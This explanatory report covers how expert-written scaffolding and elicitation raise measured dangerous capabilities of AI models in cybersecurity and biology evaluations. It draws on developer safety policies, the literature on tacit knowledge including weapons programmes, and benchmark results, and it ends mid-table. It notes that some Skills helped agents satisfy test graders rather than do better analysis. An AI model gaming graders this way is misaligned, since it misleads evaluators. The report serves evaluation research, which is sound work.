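# How expert-written scaffolding changes measured dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

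## What capability evaluations measure and what experts can add

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of the tests cover abilities that could cause serious harm, especially in biology and cybersecurity. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores its output. Some tests use multiple-choice questions, while others require long written answers, which a person or a second model grades against a list of criteria. More demanding tests run the model as an agent. Software called a scaffold (or harness) gives the model tools such as a command line, keeps its records and runs it in steps until it finishes or uses up its budget. Uplift studies instead measure how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources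 they would otherwise have.

Experts can often help a model work in their field by writing down how they would approach a task, building a tool for it or listing the steps. This material is called expert-written scaffolding, and many tests leave it out. If a real user would have it, the test score may be well below what the model could do for that user, and a developer who relies on the score may underestimate the risk.

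### How a low score enters a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and company leadership makes the final decision. A model below both levels is exempt from these requirements. The April 2025 version of the framework states that the models' "own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, which means that OpenAI's case for safety in these areas had until then rested on models doing badly in tests.

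High scores have since had the opposite effect. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development while it tested safeguards, and told the US administration that it planned a delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical, the first model to reach that level, based on automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and expert-led assessments. OpenAI explains that at this level the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A test that withheld those tools could therefore have put Astra in a lower category, with weaker safeguards.

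Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons according to who is using the model. The lower threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one is met when the model can replace a scarce world-class specialist for a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team would bring its own expertise, so a test of the bare model is a poor measure of what the team could do with it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, test results have instead fed into Risk Reports, which weigh capabilities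 together with safeguards and which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough.

### Why the score belongs to the model and the test together

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model doesn't explain how the testers drew out its abilities, it is really a claim about "a testing configuration". Good experimental evidence supports this.

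*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, which required web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In another, it acted as planner, worker and reviewer. In the third, it wrote a plan without access to tools, then carried out the plan from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

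The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled; if those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. None of the scaffolds contained specialist knowledge, so although the experiment shows that test conditions can change a score substantially, it cannot show how much an expert's contribution would change it.

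Even the format of a question can change a model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model scored 90% on a test of social bias with answer options and 99% on the same questions without them.

An agent's score can also depend on its computing time, which is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the cap step by step. About 8% of the tasks in one set of cyber tests were solved only with a cap of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For one recent model, the time horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours at 50 million. AISI concludes that a score still rising when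 the test stops is a lower bound. More computing time does not help everywhere. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. Brown concludes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators should publish a curve of performance against computing power instead of a single number.

### What an expert can supply

Expert help comes in three kinds.

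- **Written guidance** sets out how a skilled person approaches a class of tasks: what to look at first, which mistakes are common, how to tell a good result from a bad one. One current format is the Skill, a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can load when it needs it.
- **Purpose-built tools** carry out part of the job themselves. The specialist's knowledge sits in the software, and the model only has to call it.
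- **Ordered workflows** break the job into steps in the sequence a specialist would follow, with checks along the way.

A command line or a web browser does not count as expert help in this sense because it contains no knowledge of the field. A scaffold that tells the model to make a plan, as one of Starace's did, does not count either, because the model still has to work out the plan. The kinds of expert help also overlap in practice. A single Skill can contain advice, a script and an order of work, and an experiment that adds the whole Skill cannot show which part helped.

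A tester can also use generic aids, such as allowing more attempts, a bigger token budget or longer reasoning, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. These aids take money and some technical ability, but no knowledge of biology or network security. Their effects are easy to confuse with those of expert help in an experiment, because an agent that follows a careful workflow may also work for longer, and some of its improvement may then come from the extra computing time.

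The usual remedy is to run each task under matched conditions. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of Skills on ordinary work tasks, gives the agent the same instruction in a fresh copy of the same environment, with and without the Skills, and averages over three trials. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also reports two measures that help separate the effect of guidance from luck: the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in a given number of attempts, and the share it solves every time. For example, a hypothetical agent with a one-in-three chance on every task would solve about 70% of tasks at least once in three independent attempts, but only about 4% all three times. If expert guidance raised its single-attempt score from 33% to 70%, two extra attempts without guidance would give the same chance of at least one success, provided that somebody could tell which attempt had worked. That may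 be obvious for a computer program, but where it is not, recognising the successful attempt also takes expertise.

### Model elicitation, and who is able to do it

Evaluators use the term "model elicitation" for the effort to get a trained model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. It lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that debate. According to AISI, research has found gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. The expert help described above is one part of model elicitation, but most of the techniques AISI lists don't need an expert in the subject.

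Developers accepted the principle early. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found "full capability elicitation" in all three of the company policies it examined. A low score after thorough elicitation is also far better evidence of limited capability than a low score with default settings. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below High.

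How much help a test should give the model depends on the threat actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse the test is meant to represent. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can afford. They range from a lone beginner who may have none of these to a state laboratory that may have all of them. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model, report quite different scores and both be right about the actor they had in mind. Giving the model a specialist's workflow would overstate what a beginner could do alone, although a beginner could copy the workflow if a specialist published it.

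*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises that elicitation should bring out abilities at the level relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the upper limit. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It builds on a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST. That draft, which NIST opened for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

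The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns of an error in the other direction. Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they later report results for can end up with a method that works only on those questions. The Network advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at. The warning applies especially to experts, because a specialist who has read the test can write guidance that nearly gives away the answers, which would make expertise seem more valuable than it is.

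Two other activities are called "elicitation". Knowledge elicitation means getting human experts to state what they know and how they work, for instance through interviews. It supplies the material for expert-written scaffolding, and how well it succeeds limits how good that scaffolding can be. Risk analysts use "expert elicitation" to mean asking specialists for probabilities, such as the chance of a major attack within ten years. The resulting forecasts do not help a model with a task or directly measure what it can do.

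### Three measures of the gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score with better model elicitation. There are three common ways to express it. One can subtract the lower score from the higher and give the answer in percentage points, or divide the higher by the lower and give a ratio. The third measure is the normalised gain, which *SkillsBench* takes from work published by the physicist Richard Hake in 1998 on how much students learn in physics courses:

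g = (score with help − score without) / (1 − score without)

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement, so g is the share of the original failures that the help removed. Two invented cases show how much the choice matters.

| | Without help | With help | Percentage points | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 | 37.5% |
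| Case B | 80% | 90% | 10 | 1.125 | 50% |

The help did more in case A when measured in percentage points or by the ratio of success rates, but more in case B when measured by normalised gain, which is the share of failures removed. Failures fell from 80% to 50% in case A, a reduction of three-eighths, and from 20% to 10% in case B, a reduction of half.

Which ranking is more useful depends on the harm. If a single success is enough, case A looks more worrying, since a model that usually failed now succeeds half the time. But suppose a project requires ten independent steps in a row, each with the success rate in the table. The chance of completing all ten then rises from practically nothing to about 0.1% in case A, and from about 11% to 35% in case B.

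Each measure also misleads at some scores. A ratio is undefined when the first score is zero, which can easily happen on hard tests, and it exaggerates small improvements when the first score is low. A rise from 1% to 5% is fivefold, yet the model still fails 19 times in 20. Normalised gain exaggerates small improvements near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 correct gives g = 50%.

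*SkillsBench* calculates g separately for each combination of model and agent software and then takes the mean, so readers who recalculate it from the average scores may get a slightly different figure. For example, the mean of the two gains in the table is 43.75%, but averaging the scores first gives a rise from 50% to 70%, for which g is 40%.

Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. That is a gap of 29 percentage points, a ratio of 1.9 or a normalised gain of 44%. Readers can calculate all three figures from the two scores, but they can't recover the scores from the normalised gain alone. A normalised gain of 50% could mean a rise from 0% to 50% or from 98% to 99%.

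## What experts can and cannot put into words

Most expert-written scaffolding starts with a skilled person describing how they do a task. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have studied that step for more than fifty years and found that experts unintentionally leave out a great deal. The best-known statement of the problem comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to say how, and ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules that keep them upright. Know-how that its holder does not or cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge.

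If an expert has never written down something that would help an AI model, a good interviewer may get it onto paper. But if words can't convey it, the expert has to pass it on some other way, perhaps by building it into a tool or working next to the learner.

### Getting rules out of specialists

The builders of expert systems met the problem first. These programs, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoned with rules that engineers had collected from specialists. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how a Stanford team built one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests and a few facts about the patient.

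All of the PUFF program's knowledge about lung diagnosis was in 55 if-then rules. Engineers got these rules from a lung specialist in San Francisco by working through 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. As rules emerged, the engineers added them to the program and ran more cases. Wrong diagnoses exposed gaps and contradictions in the rules, which sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist. On 150 cases the team had set aside, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the team required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 weeks of engineering.

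No medical textbook contained the rules. According to Feigenbaum, much of an expert's knowledge stays private because even a willing expert can't explain it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." A second person could often uncover this knowledge, as could the expert when working through many specific problems. Feigenbaum also concluded that a program's ability came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its general method of reasoning. The supply of knowledge therefore limited what these programs could do, a problem the field came to call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

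PUFF was a favourable case. Its task was narrow, most of its inputs were measurements from a machine, and the engineers could see at once where its diagnosis differed from the specialist's, a quick check that isn't possible for many tasks.

### How interviewers help experts explain themselves

Much of the difficulty experts have in describing their work comes from practice. After years of repetition, they carry out the basic parts of a task with little conscious attention, and steps that were once separate blend into one. When they describe the task, they leave out what they no longer notice. Researchers have developed several methods of knowledge elicitation to recover these missing details.

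In a think-aloud protocol, the expert does the task while saying whatever comes to mind, and researchers analyse the transcript. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who worked out the theory in the 1980s, wanted people to voice their thoughts without explaining or justifying them, because explaining can change how a person does the task. The method captures only thoughts that reach the expert's attention, so the transcript may omit steps the expert does automatically.

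Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method from research on people such as fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert to recall one difficult incident, then goes back over it to establish when each decision came, what the expert noticed and what other options there were. Recalling a particular fire brings back details that a question about fires in general would not. But the method relies on memory and favours unusual events. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event*, a study of anaesthesia, therefore asked experts to reflect on scenarios from everyday work.

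Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, often including both of these, for describing the decisions, cues and knowledge behind a task as well as the visible actions. Analysts usually begin with existing documents and recordings, choose a form for the result (such as a list of steps or a map of decisions), interview experts, check the accounts against one another, and write up the result for its intended users. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists observation, think-aloud protocols, reviews of critical incidents and "cued recall" among the techniques.

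In cued recall, something from the task jogs the expert's memory. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) showed nine experts video clips of heart bypass operations and catalogued 137 distinct thought processes. The catalogue covered the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, so even a perfect account from one of them would have described only part of the operation. Standard questions can also serve as cues. In *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?*, interviewers took surgeons through a kidney operation and asked them a set of questions at each step, including one about anomalies.

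Drawing out what experts know through interviews is slow. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a framework for assessing surgeons, recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts, or enough that further interviews add nothing new, and allows three to six months for the analysis. Writing instructions for an AI agent alone takes an expert much less effort, but there is no interviewer to ask follow-up questions.

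### How much surgeons leave out

Writers on training often say that experts omit about 70% of what a learner needs. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (Sullivan et al., 2014), a study of surgeons, reports a similar figure, but only for part of what it measured.

The researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure to open a patient's airway, then interviewed them about it using cognitive task analysis. They interviewed three more surgeons the same way and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. The table gives the average number of steps the experts left out while teaching.

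| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The 70% omission figure fits the knowledge and decision steps, which make up 19 of the 46. Across all 46 steps, the averages add up to 27.6 omissions, or 60%. The experts mentioned about half of the action steps but explained how to do them only 13% of the time. A trainee who took notes would have recorded a fair part of the order of the work, but little about technique or when to change course.

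When the experts described the procedure without prompts, they covered 44% of the steps. Prompting by a trained interviewer raised this to 66%, which still left out about a third.

The study covered three teachers, one procedure and one university, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fields. The reference list also came from surgeons, so if they all overlooked a step, the list would omit it and the true rate of omission would be higher than the measured one. The measured rate could instead be too high, since a teacher may reasonably skip something the trainees already know. The general pattern has wider support, however. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research from various fields in which experts left out critical information about their judgements and decisions.

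### What several experts add, and what learners gain

If experts forget different things, asking more experts should fill the gaps. Chao and Salvendy tested this in 1994 with six expert programmers. No single programmer could explain much more than half of what was needed for any type of task, but together the six explained most of it.

The surgeons' figures illustrate how much the overlap matters. Suppose that each of three experts mentions 44% of the steps. If their omissions are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given step is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 18%, so together they cover about 82%. If all three miss the same steps, they still cover 44%. Real groups probably fall in between, because practice tends to make the same basic steps automatic for everyone in a profession. An extra expert from a different background may therefore recover more missing steps than one with the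 same training.

The recovered steps seem to matter for performance. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, an article on orthopaedic surgeons, describes training based on cognitive task analysis as the most effective form of cognitive training for novices, citing a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon. It also reports a hip replacement experiment in which such training led to shorter procedures, fewer errors and more accurate placement of the artificial socket. Trainees in experiments like this one get a better-organised course as well as extra information, so the gains can't all be attributed to the recovered steps. These trainees also knew little to begin with, and an experienced surgeon, or a model that has read the surgical literature, might gain much less from the same material.

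### Skills that spread by personal contact

The sociologist Harry Collins studied learners who were already experts. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had got working in 1968 and announced in 1970. The laser made a good test case because it was small and fairly inexpensive, and everyone could agree on whether a copy worked. A physicist who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had learned part of what they needed from people who had a working laser.

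Collins argued that all knowledge rests partly on unstated rules. A pupil who learns to solve an equation for *x* already knows that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, though no algebra lesson covers this. Even the most detailed instructions depend on what the reader already knows.

A later case shows how long such a gap can last. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Physicists measure this with a "quality factor", which the Russian team put as high as 400 million. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement and got far lower values. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow team that set out to learn the technique. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a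 week, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team next spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal that the visitor had left behind, then learned from him that this crystal was worse than he had thought. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the team measured a value above 100 million. One of its members later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

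Part of the skill lay in how the experimenters hung the crystal from a thread. *The trouble with replication*, a 2014 editorial in Nature, gives the greasing of the thread as an example of tacit knowledge. The greasing is no longer tacit in the sense of being unwritten, but reading about it may not be enough for a newcomer to get it right.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person.

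| Kind | Why written accounts lack it | How a learner can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it | The expert agrees to share it, or the learner visits |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Each watches the other work |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't replace pointing, demonstrating or feeling | The expert demonstrates |
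| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | The learner copies the habit, or science later explains it |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Apprenticeship and unconscious imitation |

The categories suggest different remedies for someone writing instructions. To write down concealed knowledge, an expert needs only permission and space. Mismatched salience calls for a reader who makes mistakes in front of the expert, much as PUFF did. Unrecognised knowledge is harder to capture because neither the expert nor the learner would think to raise it, though an observer who compares successful and failed attempts might spot it.

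Collins also describes how difficult procedures become routine. Personal contact makes hidden points obvious, better science turns habits into stated rules, and skills spread through a community even when nobody can put them into words. Sometimes engineers build the procedure into "turnkey" equipment, so users no longer need the skill. A purpose-built tool similarly lets an AI agent carry out a procedure without the skill it would otherwise need.

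In a 2010 book, Collins put more weight on collective knowledge, which belongs to a society as a whole. Taber, reviewing the book, explains that in Collins's view individuals draw on this knowledge by living among other people, which is why humans can fit their actions to a social setting and machines cannot. Collins wrote before large language models, which learn from an enormous written record of social life. How much of the collective knowledge that record contains is still an open question.

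### Weapons programmes and unwritten know-how

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) extends this idea from laboratories to whole organisations. The two Edinburgh sociologists proposed that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

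Their newspaper article on the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, sets out the main evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Decades later, American weapons designers told the two sociologists that computer simulations, some up to a million lines long, had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

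These delays had other causes as well. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the nuclear material took a huge industrial effort in a country devastated by war, so the four years can't be used to measure missing know-how. They also accept that a programme willing to take short cuts could produce a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence shows more clearly that documents alone did not make copying quick than how much of the delay was due to tacit knowledge. Ritchie (2023) nonetheless takes up the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

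For biological weapons, the leading version of the argument comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. In her 2012 paper, *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argued that the success of past programmes depended on less tangible factors as well as information and expertise. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It explains their results partly by how each programme organised and managed its scientists, and partly by outside conditions such as money, political priority and foreign help.

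One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases is the transfer of a Soviet anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the plant received extensive written protocols along with samples, but its staff could not make the weapon from them. They took five years to succeed, because a team from the institute had to come and work beside them to fill gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the process to the new site took years of further testing. The plant was not short of money or trained people, which makes this case more telling than a small group's failure would be.

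Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also holds that teams working together for years build up know-how that no one member fully possesses, and that much of it disappears when the team splits up. Organisations have their own habits and ways of reasoning that affect results. If this is right, even an expert with perfect recall could write down only part of what made a programme work.

Kathleen Vogel studies the people who assess the threat. Her *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* uses cases such as the Soviet anthrax programme and the supposed Iraqi mobile laboratories to show how social factors, from the laboratory up to national politics, have shaped American judgements since the 1990s. Reviewers of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book describe Vogel as a critic of a "technological frame", in which analysts count equipment and materials and pay little attention to the people who use them.

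The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) admired the book but raised several objections. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that it never defines success. The Soviet programme struggled for years to produce weapons that met military needs, but Hymans notes that an accidental release from one of its facilities in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. A programme's failure to meet an army's requirements is therefore weak evidence that the public is safe from it. Hymans also asked how such a badly organised programme achieved anything at all, and suggested that its size and fragmentation may have given scientists some freedom from Moscow.

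Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the Soviet programme had too many problems to be a good test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Lynn Eden asked whether the argument would survive newer tools such as CRISPR gene editing, which scientists introduced when the book was nearly finished. The point behind both comments is that failures under poor management don't show what a better-run group with better tools could do.

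In a 2014 paper reported by Nature, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson suggest that tacit knowledge in the life sciences is becoming explicit and spreading more widely, the reverse of what MacKenzie and Spinardi expected for nuclear weapons. One would expect this change from Collins's account of how procedures become routine. It can go far in one technique and hardly start in another, so the claim needs checking task by task. Researchers still disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill holds back beginners who have AI help.

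### What one expert's text can add to a model

A single expert who writes guidance without an interviewer will probably leave out many of the decisions and much of the detail about how to carry out each step. Knowledge spread across a team will be missing or incomplete. A test that gives a model this guidance therefore measures the effect of one text, and the expert might be able to help the model much more with more effort. Evaluators could capture more of that help by interviewing several specialists, or by having an expert watch the model fail and revise the guidance, as the PUFF team did with its rules. They would then need fresh tasks for the final test, and PUFF's 150 unused cases are a good precedent.

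The effect of an expert's advice also depends on the system that uses it. PUFF had only its 55 rules and the patient's data, so every good rule clearly improved it. A current language model has already learned a large amount of published knowledge, including some of what the expert advises.

Suppose a hypothetical task has 46 steps, like the surgeons' list. The model can already supply 30 of them, and an expert's text contains 20. If all 20 are among the model's 30, the text adds nothing. If the 20 include all 16 that the model lacks, the model now has the full procedure. If the steps in the text are unrelated to the ones the model can supply, the text adds about seven and leaves nine missing. On a task that fails when any step is missing, those seven might not raise the score, although a test that gave partial credit would show an improvement. The expert omits the same share of steps in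 every case, so an evaluator can't use the omission rate to predict which case will occur.

Expert-written scaffolding could have a small or a large effect on measured capabilities. Experts write most of the technical literature, and they probably leave out the same steps they skip when teaching, the ones they do automatically. If so, the model's gaps would be where an expert's unaided instructions are also thin, and careful interviews would help much more than quickly written instructions. PUFF's rules are evidence for a larger effect, because the specialist could state them with help even though no textbook contained them. A model may also know a fact but fail to use it at the right moment, in which case a short reminder from an expert could improve its work.

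The type of task matters too. Much cybersecurity work takes place in text, where software can record every command and its result. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may see an error message and try again. It can work out some of the steps the instructions leave out if it has enough time and can see its mistakes. Laboratory work depends partly on skilled use of the hands and eyes, which a written guide can only describe.

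## Experiments that add written expertise to AI agents

Since early 2026, several groups have measured how much written guidance helps AI agents by running them on the same tasks with and without it. Most of the tasks are ordinary professional work, such as financial analysis or data processing. A few involve cybersecurity, but none of the experiments was designed to measure dangerous capabilities.

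### An early estimate in units of training compute

Before these experiments, the best-known figure came from a review of published results, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). To compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, the review estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C uses a technique, and matching its score without the technique would take a model trained with compute C′, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

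For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Most techniques in the review had gains above 5-fold, and some were above 20-fold. These figures match the range of 5 to 20 times that AISI quotes for model elicitation.

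Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to gains on others. A calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not much else. The evidence on scaffolds was especially limited. Two of the three scaffolding techniques lacked enough data for an estimate. The third, an agent, had a gain above 10 on a coding benchmark but used about 80 times as much compute to produce its answers. Most of the techniques were generic aids, so the review could not show what a specialist's knowledge adds. Later experiments test this more directly, though they report results in percentage points and don't convert them into compute.

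### The same tasks with and without Skills

*SkillsBench*, the broadest of these experiments, has 87 tasks in eight fields. By the benchmark's own estimates, 81 of them would take a specialist more than an hour. *SkillsBench* tested 18 pairings of model and harness on every task, three times with Skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. A test program graded each run as pass or fail.

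All 18 pairings did better with Skills. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 25.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least (4.1 points), and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gained the most (25.7 points). The runs with Skills did not take materially longer, so extra working time is unlikely to explain the improvement.

| Field | Gain in points | Without Skills | With Skills | Number of tasks |
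|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

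*SkillsBench* attributes this pattern to training data, which contains a great deal of code and mathematics but fewer step-by-step accounts of how scientists process a signal or analysts investigate an intrusion. One task asked agents to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a Skill, the agents improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a Skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The method is public and was probably in the models' training data, so the Skill may have helped mainly by indicating when to use it.

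The cybersecurity figure depends heavily on very few tasks. On one network intrusion detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. If that task is among the seven in the cybersecurity row, it contributes nearly 12 of the 18.9 points, and the other six tasks gained about 8.5 points on average.

Stronger models still benefited from Skills. GPT-5.5 had the best score without Skills, 51.5% in the OpenHands harness, and Skills raised it to 67.3%. GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4%, higher than any model scored without Skills. A ranking of models without Skills would therefore have been a poor guide to what the weaker ones could do with them.

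The harness also affected how much the same Skills raised scores. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, its developer's harness, but only 11.1 in OpenHands, although its scores without Skills were nearly equal (43.0% and 42.1%).

### How far to trust the average

A Skill that contained the answer would invalidate the comparison. *SkillsBench* therefore required each Skill to cover a class of problems and to come from a public repository or the contributor's earlier professional experience. The task instructions could not say which Skill to use. An automatic check rejected any Skill containing file names, constants, commands or outputs specific to the solution, and human reviewers then examined the Skills that passed. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed the full process.

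These rules exclude answer keys but not all knowledge of the test. An audit of the ten tasks with the largest gains found that some Skills specified the exact file format the test program inspected, or a property of the answer that it checked. A specialist might give a colleague the same advice, but part of the gain may come from satisfying the test program rather than from better analysis.

A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the tasks. They required tasks to be much easier with Skills than without, and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare one Skill with another, but it probably inflates the average gain. For example, if they had rejected a hypothetical 20 tasks on which Skills made no difference, including them would lower the average gain from 16.6 points to 13.5.

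The Skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public Skills in general. Good Skills suit an evaluator who wants to represent a skilled threat actor, so for that purpose only the selection of tasks is a reason to discount the result.

A replication in finance found a gain of similar size. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested nine models on 12 kinds of investment task, scoring each answer from 0 to 1. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, human-written Skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. A repeat with a different harness found a larger rise, from 0.354 to 0.679. The gains were greatest in building portfolios and assessing risk, which required several steps of calculation. Skills made no difference when agents pulled standard figures from company filings, which they could already do fairly well.

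Bek and colleagues also found that agents with Skills used slightly fewer tokens on average than agents without them, so extra computing does not account for the improvement. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the tools, because the agents without Skills also lacked the tested calculation scripts that came with the Skills.

### Skills that models write for themselves

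Evaluators would not need an expert if a model could write equally good guidance. *SkillsBench* tested whether models could do so, using three pairings of model and harness. An agent first studied the task and wrote a Skill without attempting a solution. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that Skill to help it.

| Model and harness | No Skills | Self-written Skills | Human-written Skills |
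|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
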